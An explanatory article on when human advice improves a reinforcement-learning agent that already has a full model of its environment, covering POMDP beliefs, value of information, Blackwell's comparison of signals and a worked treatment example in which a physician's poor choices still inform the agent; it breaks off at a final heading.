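# When human guidance improves a reinforcement-learning agent that already has a full model of its environment

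## What a complete model tells an agent, and what it leaves out

Reinforcement learning is a branch of artificial intelligence that deals with agents, which are programs or robots that choose a series of actions to collect as much reward as they can. An agent usually starts out not knowing how its environment works and learns by trial and error. People can speed this up with examples, corrections or praise. Their help often loses its value once the agent has a perfect model of the environment, but not always, because a model describes how the environment behaves in each situation, and the agent may still not know which situation it is in.

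Suppose a hospital uses a program to choose treatments for an illness. A drug helps patients who are responsive to it and harms those who are resistant. The program has the exact probability that each kind of patient will recover with and without the drug, and that a responsive patient will become resistant before the next visit. But its measurements don't show which kind of patient it is treating. The physician can tell, having talked with the patient and watched her walk in. Even a physician who knows much less about recovery rates, and perhaps prescribes badly, can therefore have information that the program lacks.

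### States, models and policies

A *state* is a description of the situation that includes everything bearing on what can happen next. In each state the agent picks an *action*, written x. It then receives a *reward*, a number that measures how well things are going, and the environment moves to a new state. The *transition function* gives the probability of each possible next state for every combination of state and action, and the *reward function* gives the expected reward. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing actions. Since rewards keep arriving, designers usually have the agent maximise the expected value of a discounted sum,

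r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …,

in which the *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, point out that this equals the expected plain total when the process has a chance of 1 − γ of ending at each step. A discount factor of 0.99 therefore suits an agent with about a hundred steps ahead of it on average.

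Together these pieces form a *Markov decision process*, or MDP. "Markov" means that the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, in the textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, treat this as a requirement on how the state is described, not on how the world behaves. If yesterday's dose still matters today, today's state should include it.

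An MDP also assumes that the agent sees the state. Planning with a known model is then routine. The agent works out the best action for the last step, uses the value of that step to work out the best action for the step before it, and continues back to the first step. *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* (Dobson, Jog and Shiu, 2026) gives a running time on the order of K⁴ when the number of states, the number of actions and the length of the task are all at most K.

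The treatment program sees only part of the state, denoted s, such as a blood value on the chart. It does not see the *hidden state* u, which here is whether the patient is responsive or resistant. A *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP, describes such a case by adding an *observation function*, which gives the probability of each reading that the agent might receive in each state. A *full model* consists of the true transition, reward and observation functions, but does not include the current state. Kaelbling and colleagues likewise assume "a complete and correct model" of the world's dynamics, and their opening example is a robot that is lost in an office building despite having a map of it. Even with an accurate map, the robot may be almost certain that it is in the northeast corner of either the fourth floor or the seventh without knowing which.

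### How an agent keeps track of what it cannot see

An agent in this position can maintain a *belief*: a probability for every state it might be in, given everything it has seen and done. Each action and each new reading changes the belief by Bayes' rule. Write z for the whole state (s and u together), b for the old belief, x for the action and o for the reading that follows it. The new belief b′ is

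$$b'(z') = \frac{P(o \mid z', x)\,\sum_{z} T(z, x, z')\, b(z)}{P(o \mid b, x)}$$

where T is the transition function. The sum carries the old belief forward through the transition function, and so gives the probability of each state before the reading arrives. The factor in front of it is the probability of the reading in that state. The denominator is the overall probability of the reading, and it only makes the new probabilities add up to one.

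Suppose the program gives even odds that a patient was resistant at the last visit. Between visits, a responsive patient turns resistant with probability 0.2, and a resistant patient stays resistant. Before any test, the chance of resistance is therefore 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.6. A laboratory test that is right 80% of the time for either kind of patient then comes back "resistant". *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Spaan, 2012) uses the same accuracy in a two-state example. Resistance gets a weight of 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, and responsiveness gets 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08. Dividing 0.48 by the total of 0.56 gives a belief of about 0.86 that the patient is resistant. If the test had come back "responsive", that belief would be 0.12 / 0.44, or about 0.27.

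Spaan also gives the extreme case of a sensor that returns the same reading in both states. The probability of that reading is the same in both states, so it cancels out of the formula, and the program's belief stays at the 0.6 it had computed from the transition function.

An agent with a useless sensor can still do well if it remembers what it has done. Spaan describes a problem with two states that look identical. In each state, one action gives a reward of r and moves the agent to the other state, while the other action gives a reward of −r and leaves the agent where it is. The two actions swap roles between the states. An agent without memory that always takes the same action gets stuck after at most one success. An agent that remembers its last action can alternate between the two, so it receives −r at most once and earns r on every step after that. Hidden state therefore does lasting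 harm only when the agent's own history doesn't reveal it.

### Why a human might have something to add

People can improve an agent's decisions for three different reasons, and it matters which one applies because each has different alternatives to human help.

The agent's model may be incomplete. For example, a pharmacist might point out an interaction between two drugs that the agent has never encountered. The agent would have learned this anyway with enough experience.

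An agent may also have a complete model but too little computing power to solve the problem. Sutton and Barto note that a person may know exactly how a Rubik's cube works and still be unable to solve it. An expert who suggests a good move in such a case saves the agent a search that a faster machine could have carried out.

The agent may instead lack information about the current state, as the treatment program and the lost robot do. Neither more experience with how patients respond nor a faster processor will identify the patient in the room. Kaelbling and colleagues explain that a properly computed belief already contains everything the agent's past actions and observations can reveal about the present state. Only a new signal can improve on it. Because of this lack of information, human guidance remains valuable to an agent with a full model, however long it trains.

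In practice, agents that are short of information tend to be short of computation too, because planning becomes much harder when part of the state is hidden. The agent can no longer look up an action for each state. It may have to consider its entire history, and the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the length of the task. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987), in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, proved that exact planning in this setting is PSPACE-complete. This makes it as hard as any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, and very probably impossible to solve in polynomial time. They also showed that even unlimited preparation would most likely not let an agent carry out an optimal policy efficiently while acting. Bovy, Probine and colleagues (2026), in *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs*, note in their survey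 of known results that the problem is undecidable for tasks that never end and have discounted rewards. They add that finite tasks remain PSPACE-hard even when the agent has an even chance of seeing the true state at every step.

These are worst cases. Lauri, Hsu and Pajarinen (2022), in *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes in Robotics*, recommend exact methods only for problems with up to a few dozen states, but report great success with approximate methods that rely on sampling and simulation. Dobson and colleagues found that near-optimal planning takes quasipolynomial time, which is only somewhat worse than polynomial, under one condition. The condition is that some rule for guessing the state from the latest reading alone is right with at least a fixed probability ρ, whatever the true state is.

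A problem can be easy to plan for even when the agent cannot observe the fact that matters most. With two states, for example, a coin flip satisfies their condition at ρ = 1/2 even if the sensor returns nothing useful. With unlimited computation, the treatment program would find the best policy available to a decision-maker who sees only the chart, but it would still lack whatever the physician learned from seeing the patient.

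### The human as teacher

Most research on human guidance has dealt with agents whose model of the environment is incomplete. *Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice* (Najar and Chetouani, 2020) traces the idea to John McCarthy's "Advice Taker" of 1959, a proposed system that could learn by being told, and surveys the methods developed since. A person can demonstrate the task, give feedback on the agent's last action by grading it or naming a better one, or offer guidance on the next action, which can be as specific as recommending a single action.

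That last kind of message may be word for word what a physician would tell a treatment program, but the agent uses it differently. In the methods that Najar and Chetouani review, the agent learns from the advice what to do in a certain type of situation, and it retains what it learned after the teacher leaves.

Reward shaping, in which the agent receives extra rewards during training, shows the limits of this role most exactly. Let Φ be any fixed function that scores states, with a high score for states that the trainer considers promising. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that a bonus built from differences in Φ leaves the optimal policy of an MDP unchanged. For a move from z to z′ the bonus is

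γΦ(z′) − Φ(z).

Over an endless run, these bonuses cancel out except for the starting state's score, which no action can change. Ng and colleagues also proved that no other form of bonus is guaranteed to be safe without further assumptions about the environment. Wiewiora (2003) showed that a learner receiving these bonuses makes the same updates as one that receives none but takes its initial value estimates from Φ. Shaping rewards this way gives the agent a better first guess but doesn't change the best policy it can reach.

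Recent work mostly takes the same view. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, presents shaping as a supplement that can speed up learning, while in the classical setting the original objective is still the measure of success. *CueLearner* (2025) recommends training a second policy to imitate the human teacher, because that policy can then cover new states without human supervision.

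In *Broad-Persistent Advising in Interactive Reinforcement Learning via Latent State Encoding* (2026), the agent stores advice and retrieves it when it meets a similar state. One of the test tasks is a version of Ant, a simulated walking robot, in which the agent cannot observe the complete state. The paper reports better performance early in training on this task. But stored advice was given at an earlier moment, so it gives the agent no new information about what is hidden now.

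### Questioning whether the human can leave

Junzhe Zhang and Elias Bareinboim first challenged the idea that people matter only as teachers, and can be removed once the agent has learned, in a 2017 workshop paper, *Human-Assisted Agent for Sequential Decision-Making*. Their example was a physician who sets drug doses partly by noticing a patient's balance, pupils and mood, which may not appear in any record. They compared an agent that replaces the physician with one that sees the physician's decision before making its own. Bareinboim, Andrew Forney and Judea Pearl had studied a simpler version in 2015, in which each choice has no effect on later ones. The workshop paper extended the analysis to choices that change the next state.

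Zhang and Bareinboim developed the argument in a 2020 technical report that became a conference paper, *Can Humans Be out of the Loop?* (2022). In the paper, they challenge the assumption that human instructors are no longer needed after training. They compare two agents that both have the true transition and reward functions, so neither has anything left to learn about how the environment works. The *unassisted agent* plans from what it observes. The *advice-using agent* also sees the human's *intended action*, x′, before it chooses its action, x. They proved that an optimal advice-using agent never does worse than the unassisted one, and that the two do equally well whenever the human's choice depends only on things the agent can also see. In their simulated treatment problem, the physician prescribes worse than chance, but the agent that takes the prescriptions into account still does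 much better than the unassisted agent.

Kaelbling and colleagues had already treated people as a source of information. They listed asking for directions among the things a lost robot might do, and they needed no special machinery for it because an answer is just another observation in a POMDP. Zhang and Bareinboim showed that the human's own decision, even a bad one, can also carry information, and they worked out when it does. Asmar and Kochenderfer (2025) later took up the practical side in *Learning to Trust*, where they built an agent that estimates how reliable its adviser is and can choose when to ask.

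### Watching a choice and making one

In the study of cause and effect, an *unobserved confounder* is a hidden variable that affects both the human's choice and the outcome. Resistance to the drug is one because it influences both what the physician prescribes and whether the patient recovers.

Suppose half of all patients are responsive and half resistant, and that with the drug 90% of responsive patients recover but only 20% of resistant ones. The physician can tell the two kinds apart and gives the drug only to responsive patients, so in the hospital's records 90% of the patients who took it recovered. If the program takes over and gives the drug to everybody, the recovery rate is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55.

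Neither figure contains an error. The first is the probability of recovery given that a patient received the drug, in a hospital where the physician decides who receives it:

P(recovery | x = drug) = 0.9.

The second is the probability of recovery when someone sets the treatment from outside, whatever the physician would have done. Pearl's notation marks the difference with the word "do":

P(recovery | do(x = drug)) = 0.55.

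While the physician chose the treatment, the drug went to patients whom it would help. Once the program sets the treatment without the physician, its choice no longer depends on whether the patient is resistant, and its own trials will converge on 0.55 however many it runs.

A full model contains the separate rates of 90% and 20%, but the program cannot determine which rate applies to the current patient unless it reads the physician's intended action before acting. If the physician is about to withhold the drug, the patient is resistant, and the program can predict a 20% chance of recovery if it gives the drug anyway. If the physician is about to prescribe the drug, the predicted chance is 90%. The program still sets the treatment, so the final action x no longer depends on the physician, while the intended action x′ still depends on what the physician saw. Zhang and Bareinboim call this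 a counterfactual question: what would happen to this patient under x, given that the physician was about to choose x′?

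## What hidden state costs an agent that plans perfectly

The treatment program has the correct recovery rates with the drug, 90% for responsive patients and 20% for resistant ones, but it can't observe which type it is treating. Suppose that half of each type recover without the drug, and that the two types are again equally common. A program that could tell them apart would give the drug only to responsive patients, and 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 70% of all patients would recover. A program that can't tell them apart has to treat everyone alike. If everyone gets the drug, 55% recover, and if nobody does, 50% recover, so the program gives it to everyone. This is the best choice it can make without observing each patient's type, but 15 fewer patients in every hundred recover than if it could.

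### Why seeing the state never lowers the expected reward

Write Q(z, x) for the expected reward from taking action x in state z, and b(z) for the probability of that state. An agent that sees the state takes the best action in each one and earns, on average,

$$V_{\text{sight}} = \sum_z b(z)\,\max_x Q(z,x).$$

An agent that does not see it has to settle on one action for all the states it might be in:

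$$V_{\text{no sight}} = \max_x \sum_z b(z)\,Q(z,x).$$

In each state, any given action yields at most what the best action for that state yields, so its average over the states is at most V_sight. This applies to the action that the agent without sight would choose, so V_no sight ≤ V_sight. The two values are equal exactly when one action is best in every state with positive probability. For example, if the drug cured 60% of resistant patients instead of 20%, the program would give it to everybody whether or not it could tell which patients were resistant.

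In tasks with many steps, an agent that sees the state can ignore what it sees and follow any policy open to an agent that doesn't, so its best policy is at least as good. *Optimal sequential decision-making for error propagation mitigation in digital twins* (2026) measures the loss from partial observability as the difference in value between the two agents' best policies over a whole task. In that paper, the agent uses a classifier to identify the system's state, and the difference is the most that a perfect classifier could add.

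The same argument applies to a signal that reveals only part of the state, such as a physician's opinion. A single decision-maker that interprets the signal correctly can ignore it, so receiving it for free cannot lower the expected reward, though it might not raise it.

### A guess between two states

Suppose an environment has two hidden states, A and B, and the agent chooses between two actions, also called A and B. The reward is 1 if the action matches the state and 0 if not. If the two states are equally likely, an agent that can't see the state earns 0.5 on average, and one that can see it earns 1.

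If an adviser names the correct state with probability q, following the advice earns an expected reward of q and doing the opposite earns 1 − q, so an agent that knows q can earn the larger of the two. An adviser who is right half the time leaves the expected reward at 0.5, while one who is right 80% of the time raises it to 0.8. An adviser who is right 20% of the time also raises it to 0.8, because the agent does the opposite of the advice.

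The 80% adviser doesn't help if the agent already has good reason to believe that the state is A with probability 0.9. If the adviser names B, state A gets a weight of 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 and state B gets 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, so the probability of B rises to 0.08 / 0.26, or about 0.31. The agent still chooses A, as it does when the adviser names A. It therefore earns 0.9 on average, the same as without the adviser.

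If p is the probability of the likelier state and q is at least one half, the adviser adds q − p when that is positive and nothing otherwise:

| Probability of the likelier state | 60% adviser adds | 80% adviser adds | 95% adviser adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |

The zeros follow from the shape of the graph of the agent's expected reward against its belief in A. The graph is a V, with a low point of 0.5 at even odds and a height of 1 at either end. A signal moves the agent's belief to one of several new values, whose average, weighted by probability, is the old belief. From even odds, the 80% adviser moves the belief to 0.2 or 0.8. These lie on different arms of the V, and both give an expected reward of 0.8, up from 0.5. From 0.9, the same adviser moves the belief to 0.97 or 0.69. Both lie on the same straight arm, so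 the average expected reward stays at 0.9.

In larger problems the graph is still *convex*, meaning that it never bends downwards. Laouar, Ho and Sunberg (2026), in *Leveraging the Value of Information in POMDP Planning*, use this to show that taking readings into account never lowers the value of a plan. Their planner also uses the flat stretches, ignoring readings wherever they would add less than a set fraction of the plan's value. With three actions and ten possible readings, a planner that looks five steps ahead must consider 24.3 million histories if it distinguishes the readings, but only 243 if it ignores them. In simulations on several standard problems, their planner outperformed others that had the same limited time, because it could look further ahead.

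### Howard's value of information

The *value of information* is the expected reward when a signal arrives before the decision, minus the expected reward without the signal. Ronald Howard worked out the idea in his 1966 paper *Information Value Theory* (reprinted in Howard and Matheson, *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*, 1984). He imagined a clairvoyant who offers to reveal an unknown quantity, and asked how much a decision-maker should pay to learn it.

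In Howard's example, a company bids for a contract that goes to the lowest bidder. Its own cost is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and the lowest rival bid anywhere between 0 and 2. With no further information, the company should bid 5/4, for an expected profit of 27/96. Learning its own cost in advance would add only 1/96 to that profit, while learning the lowest rival bid would add 27/96.

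Knowing the rival bid is worth 27 times as much as knowing the company's own cost, although the bid's range is only twice as wide. Howard explains that a company that knows the rival bid can decide whether it wins the contract, whereas one that knows only its own cost cannot. He therefore rejected measures of information based only on probabilities, such as those from Claude Shannon's theory of communication, as guides to what information is worth. Laouar and colleagues make a similar point about planners that seek whatever most reduces their uncertainty. An agent may be very unsure about something that doesn't affect what it should do.

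Learning both quantities would add 29/96, which is more than the two separate gains combined. The guessing game can produce the same effect. With a prior probability of 0.9 for A, a single 80% adviser is worth nothing. But two such advisers with independent errors will sometimes both name B. State B then has a weight of 0.1 × 0.8² = 0.064 against 0.9 × 0.2² = 0.036 for A, so the agent switches to B. The pair is worth the difference, 0.028. Testing the advisers one at a time would miss this value.

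The value of information is an average, and information can do harm in a particular case, as Howard noted in a follow-up paper in the same collection. Suppose the company learns that its cost will be 0.9, which makes its best bid 1.45. If the lowest rival bid is 1.3, the company loses a contract that its original bid of 1.25 would have won at a profit of 0.35. A single case in which advice made things worse is therefore poor evidence that the advice was worthless.

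### When one signal is better for every decision

Howard's value depends on the decision at hand. The statistician David Blackwell had earlier looked for a ranking of signals that holds for every decision. In *Comparison of Experiments* (1951), he calls one signal more informative than another if, in every decision problem, it allows any result the other allows.

An agent with an 80% adviser can do at least as well in any task as one with a 60% adviser, because it can imitate the weaker adviser by adding noise. If it reverses each message with probability 1/3, whatever the state is, the result is right 0.8 × 2/3 + 0.2 × 1/3 = 60% of the time. Economists call the noisier signal a *garbling* of the other. *Multi-agent decision making* (2026) gives the general definition, in which the noise may depend on the original message but not on the state.

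Blackwell's 1951 paper proved that a signal is always at least as informative as its garblings. For two states, it also proved the harder converse, that a more informative signal can always be garbled to reproduce a less informative one. It left open whether the converse holds for more states. Blackwell's *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953) credited Charles Stein and Seymour Sherman with settling the question for signals with finitely many outcomes, and removed that restriction. In practice, the converse means that if a signal is not a garbling of another, it is strictly better than the other for at least one decision, as the proof in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) makes clear.

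For many pairs of signals, neither is better in every case. Suppose one physician flags every resistant patient but also half of the responsive ones, while a colleague never flags a responsive patient but misses half of the resistant ones. At the recovery rates given at the start of this section, 60% of patients recover when the program has the first physician's flags and 62.5% when it has the colleague's. If 70% of patients recovered without the drug instead of 50%, the figures would be 75% and 70%, making the first physician's flags more useful.

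For two states and yes-or-no signals, Blackwell's test compares the most extreme beliefs each signal can produce. Starting from even odds, the program assigns resistance a probability of 0 or 2/3 after hearing from the first physician, and 1/3 or 1 after hearing from the colleague. Neither range contains the other, so neither signal is better for every decision. QuantEcon's *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments* gives the general version, in which a more informative signal spreads the agent's possible beliefs more widely.

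With three states, a very weak signal can be more useful for some decisions than a much stronger one, so the stronger one doesn't rank above it. Blackwell considers a test that is never positive in the first state, positive half the time in the second, and always positive in the third. A test that is positive 49%, 50% and 52% of the time in those states looks far weaker. If the states are equally likely, the strong test always leaves the probability of the second state at exactly one third, while the weak test moves it slightly. Only the weak test helps an agent whose best action depends on whether the state is the second one and changes when that probability crosses one third.

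A human and a set of instruments will often be impossible to rank by informativeness either, because each picks up something the other misses. An agent with a human adviser can use both. Its history plus the human's message is always at least as informative as its history alone, because deleting the message is a form of garbling.

### Why further computation adds no information

Suppose that an agent computes something from its history h, such as a summary, a prediction or a long simulation. Call the result f(h). Anyone who has h can work out f(h), so for every state z

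P(z | h, f(h)) = P(z | h).

Anything the agent computes from its history leaves its belief about the current state unchanged. Adding random numbers makes no difference, because they don't depend on the current state. In Blackwell's terms, the output is a garbling of the history. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) applies this to explanations of an AI model's predictions. If a program generates an explanation from the input features and the prediction, the explanation adds no information for a decision to what those two already contain.

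This rules out several apparent substitutes for a human. The treatment program could simulate a million patients from its model, but the simulated outcomes would not depend on whether the patient in the room is resistant. A second copy of the program with the same chart would reach the same belief. This argument assumes that the agent draws every valid conclusion from its history. Real agents often fail to do so, and extra computation may well improve their decisions. Computation can also help an agent decide which laboratory test to order, but the new information then comes from the test.

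### Four conditions for human input to help

*An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends keeping human intuition in the loop for as long as it has access to information about the task, even after the agent has built its model. This access is necessary, but the guessing game showed that it is not enough. Human input raises the expected reward only if four conditions hold.

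**To help the agent, the input must depend on the hidden state even after accounting for the agent's history.** Suppose a physician bases every prescription entirely on a laboratory result that the program also has. Across all patients, the prescriptions will be strongly correlated with resistance. Among patients with the same result, however, the prescriptions provide no information about resistance, so the program gains nothing by reading them. A correlation in the hospital's records therefore does not show that the physician has any information that the program lacks.

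**Hidden state lowers a perfect planner's reward only if it changes which action is best.** If the drug is the better choice for both kinds of patient, a perfect diagnosis doesn't improve that decision. Laouar and colleagues observe that different readings can lead to very different beliefs that still support the same action. In a task with many steps, later actions count too, because a diagnosis that doesn't change today's dose may matter at the next visit.

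A signal helps only if it arrives before the agent chooses and is strong enough to change the choice. The 80% adviser's signal is too weak when the agent is already 90% sure. Even a physician with perfect judgement can't help if the program has already given the only dose, though a late opinion can improve the next dose if the patient needs more and is still resistant.

**The agent must be able to interpret the signal.** A full model covers the agent's own observations, but not necessarily how a particular person makes choices. Suppose the two states are equally likely, and the agent thinks its adviser is equally likely to be right 80% of the time or 20% of the time. Either message then leaves the belief at even odds, so the advice doesn't help with a first decision, even though the adviser has real information. An agent that mistakes a 20% adviser for an 80% one does worse. It earns 0.2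 on average by following the advice, when it could have earned 0.5 by guessing. Howard remarked that a clairvoyant might be imperfect through "incompetence or mendacity". The same calculations still apply, but the agent needs to know how often the errors occur.

### How the agent's own sensing and memory narrow the gap

An agent's own sensors can make a human adviser redundant. If the agent in the guessing game at even odds first runs its own test, which is right 80% of the time, it becomes 80% sure of one state. An adviser who is also right 80% of the time, with errors independent of the test's, would have added 0.3 before the test but adds nothing after it. An adviser who is right 90% of the time would have added 0.4 before the test and adds 0.1 after it.

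Better sensing never widens the gap between an agent's performance and what it could achieve if it saw the full state, but it can make an adviser more useful. When the prior probability of A is 0.9, an 80% adviser is worth nothing to an agent without a test and 0.028 to an agent that has already run one, because the test and the adviser together can overturn the prior. Whether a new sensor replaces or complements a human adviser therefore depends on the problem, and designers have to work it out for the signals they have.

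Memory can close most of the gap without any sensor. Suppose that in Spaan's task with two identical-looking states, the agent earns 1 each time it moves to the other state and −1 each time it fails to move, with a discount factor of 0.9. An agent that sees the state earns a discounted total of 10. One that always repeats the same action earns −8 at best, and one that flips a coin at each step earns 0 on average. An agent that remembers its last action earns at least 8.

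Memory works so well here because the first action leaves the agent in the same state wherever it started, so it knows where it is from then on. If both starting states are equally likely, the agent averages 9. A human who told it the starting state would raise that average to 10, and also telling it the state at each later step would not raise it further.

### Why full sight can be a misleading target

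The difference between the reward an agent could earn if it saw the full state and the most it can earn without seeing it limits how much any adviser can add. But this difference may be a poor guide to how much an available adviser will add. Suppose a safe has 10,000 equally likely combinations, and the agent has one attempt to open it for a reward of 1. An agent that can see the combination earns 1, while the best policy without it earns 0.0001 on average. The difference is almost the whole reward, but a human who doesn't know the combination can't help the agent earn any more of it.

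Such an agent would look like a very poor planner if it were judged against one that sees the full state. Part of an agent's shortfall may come from a poor policy, which it can improve by learning or planning better. The rest comes from missing information, and no amount of learning can make up for that. In the safe example, the whole shortfall comes from missing information.

With human help, the appropriate standard is the best policy that uses the agent's own history and the signals that this particular human can give. Its value lies between the other two:

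V_unassisted ≤ V_advised ≤ V_sight.

For the 80% adviser at even odds, these values are 0.5, 0.8 and 1. The adviser can close three fifths of the gap between 0.5 and 1, and there is no reason to expect better training to close the rest.

Advice can reach the upper limit only if the adviser can report the entire state. *Oracular Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Armstrong-Crews and Veloso, 2007) studies that special case. The agent gets no observations from its environment, but at any step it can give up a fixed amount of reward to learn its exact state from an oracle, which may be a person or a very accurate sensor. In the guessing game with a prior of 0.9, the oracle's answer would be worth up to 0.1. An ordinary adviser, who sees only part of the state or sees it unreliably, is worth less than that, so an agent that valued the advice as a full report of the state would give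 up too much reward for it.

An agent can also plan badly by assuming that it will soon see the full state. Spaan discusses a popular shortcut called QMDP, which scores each action as if the agent will know the state from the next step onwards. This is much easier to compute than an exact plan, and it works well in some tasks. But an agent that expects its uncertainty to disappear anyway has no reason to gather information. If asking a human and waiting both take one step and give the same immediate reward, QMDP rates them equally, even when asking is the only way to learn the state.

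## A treatment problem in which poor advice helps

Zhang and Bareinboim simulated a treatment problem, small enough to solve by hand, in which the gap between an unassisted agent and an advised one is extreme. An agent that knows the whole model but works alone does only slightly better than a coin flip. If it also learns what the physician intends to do, it does as well as an agent that sees everything, even though this physician picks the worse treatment at every visit.

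### The patient, the physician and the tables

A patient with a long-term condition visits a hospital regularly. At each visit, the physician measures whether the patient's level of corticosteroid, a hormone, is low or high, and then gives or withholds a drug. The reward is 1 if the patient is healthy afterwards and 0 if not.

The patient's mood (positive or negative) and wealth (wealthy or poor) also affect the outcome. The physician knows both, but the agent that the hospital wants to install does not, because of privacy concerns. The hormone level is therefore the observed state s, while mood and wealth make up the hidden state u. Mood and wealth are redrawn at random at every visit, each taking either value with probability 1/2.

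The physician's rule is an *exclusive-or*. She prescribes the drug if an odd number of these statements are true: the hormone level is high, the mood is negative, the patient is poor. The paper gives no medical reason for this rule. The next table shows the probability of a healthy outcome in each case, with the physician's choice in bold.

| Hormone level | Treatment | Positive mood, wealthy | Positive mood, poor | Negative mood, wealthy | Negative mood, poor |
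|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | No drug | **0.2** | 0.9 | 0.8 | **0.3** |
| Low | Drug | 0.9 | **0.2** | **0.3** | 0.8 |
| High | No drug | 0.7 | **0.2** | **0.1** | 0.8 |
| High | Drug | **0.2** | 0.7 | 0.8 | **0.1** |

The treatment also affects the hormone level at the next visit. If the level is low now, it will be low next time with probability 0.9 without the drug and 0.7 with it. If it is high now, it will be low next time with probability 0.3 without the drug and 0.8 with it.

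### Working out the answer by hand

An agent that sees only a low hormone level has to average over the four equally likely combinations of mood and wealth. Without the drug, the chance of a healthy outcome is

(0.2 + 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.3) / 4 = 0.55,

and with the drug the same four numbers appear in a different order, so the average is again 0.55. At a high hormone level, both treatments come to 0.45. As far as the present visit goes, the agent has no reason to prefer either one.

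The physician's choices are the bold numbers. They average 0.25 at a low hormone level and 0.15 at a high one. The numbers that are not bold show what happens when someone does the opposite of what she intends:

| Hormone level | Drug for everyone | Drug for no one | Physician's choice | Opposite of her choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.85 |
| High | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.75 |

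When the hormone level is low and she intends to withhold the drug, the agent can infer that the patient is either cheerful and wealthy or unhappy and poor. It can't tell which, but it doesn't need to, because the drug is the much better treatment in both cases.

The long-run average reward depends on how often the hormone level is low. At either level, the physician prescribes the drug at half of visits, and so does an agent that flips a coin or one that always reverses her choice. So under all three policies, a low level stays low with probability 0.8, and a high level becomes low with probability 0.55. In the long run, the share p of visits with a low level satisfies p = 0.8p + 0.55(1 − p), so p = 0.733. The average reward is then 0.733 × 0.25 + 0.267 × 0.15 = 0.223 for the physician, 0.523 for the coin flip and 0.823 for the agent that reverses her choice.

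The best unassisted policy can improve on the coin flip only by influencing the hormone level. It withholds the drug when the level is low and gives it when the level is high. This keeps the level low at 89% of visits and raises the average to 0.539.

An advice-using agent could also steer the hormone level, but doing so would reduce its total reward. Under the reversing policy, a low level at the next visit leads to about 0.13 more future reward than a high one, and the choice of treatment changes the probability of a low level by at most 0.5. Steering therefore gains at most about 0.07, while following the physician's choice instead of reversing it loses 0.6 immediately. The better treatment in every column is the one the physician rejects, so an agent that saw mood and wealth directly would make exactly the same choices as one that sees her intended action instead.

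### What the simulations found

Zhang and Bareinboim ran two experiments on the problem. In the planning experiment, the agents received the complete model in advance and computed their policies from it. In the learning experiment, they started without the model and learned by trial and error. Both experiments used a discount factor of 0.99, so an agent can earn at most about 100 in a single run, or *episode*.

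| Policy | Long-run average per visit, from the tables | Planning, total reward | Learning, reward per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician | 0.223 | 4,649 | 19.2 |
| Random treatment | 0.523 | 12,147 | 49.2 |
| Unassisted agent | 0.539 | 12,162 | 50.2 |
| Advice-using agent | 0.823 | 19,650 | 79.3 |

In the learning experiment, the advice-using agent took about 25 episodes to settle on its policy, while a version that started with 5,000 records of the physician's decisions took two. The unassisted learner ended up close to the random policy. Lack of practice does not explain this result, because the unassisted planner, which had nothing to learn, did no better relative to random treatment.

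The printed tables imply the same ranking as the simulations, but different totals. The workshop version of the paper describes its totals as sums over 250 episodes. If the planning totals are too, the long-run averages imply about 5,580 for the physician, 13,080 for random treatment, 13,470 for the unassisted agent and 20,580 for the advice-using agent. The reported totals are all lower. Three of them fit almost perfectly if the simulation treated the printed chances of a low level at the next visit as chances of a high level. That would give 4,650 for the physician, 12,150 for random treatment and 19,650 for the advice-using agent. It would not explain the unassisted agent's total, since the best policy would then earn about 12,500.

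The workshop version prints the same tables, and its totals agree more closely with them. In it, Zhang and Bareinboim reported totals of 13,076 for the planner without advice and 20,211 for the planner with it. The corresponding totals for the learners were 13,278 and 20,574, and the second learner had the physician's records to start from. The main finding is unaffected, because advice adds roughly 0.3 per visit under either reading of the table.

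### Why advice cannot lower the optimum

For a single decision, the proof takes one line. Write Y_x for the outcome that would follow if the treatment were x, whatever the physician intended. An unassisted agent that sees s can earn at most

$$\max_x E[Y_x \mid s] = \max_x \sum_{x'} P(x' \mid s)\,E[Y_x \mid s, x'] \;\le\; \sum_{x'} P(x' \mid s)\,\max_x E[Y_x \mid s, x'].$$

The equality splits the patients by what the physician intends. On the left of the inequality, the agent has to choose one treatment for both groups, while on the right it may choose a different one for each. At a low hormone level, the left side is 0.55 and the right side is ½ × 0.85 + ½ × 0.85 = 0.85. *Optimal regimes for algorithm-assisted human decision-making* (Stensrud, Laurendeau and Sarvet, 2024) gives this proof for medical treatments, where the physician's intention is her answer when asked, just before the decision,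 what she would do.

Zhang and Bareinboim extend the result to a series of decisions. An agent that uses advice can ignore the physician's intentions and follow any policy available to the unassisted agent, so its best policy is at least as good.

The advice-using agent can also do what the physician intends at every visit, so its best policy never does worse than the physician either. The unassisted agent has no such guarantee. Laurendeau, Sarvet and Stensrud (2026) point out in *Optimal sequential decision-making with initiation regimes* that even a treatment policy derived from a large, perfectly executed randomised trial may do worse than physicians who have information the trial didn't record.

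These results are for the best policy, which depends on interpreting the physician's choices correctly. In this problem, an agent that assumed the physician was competent and followed her would average 0.223.

### When the agent can do without the human

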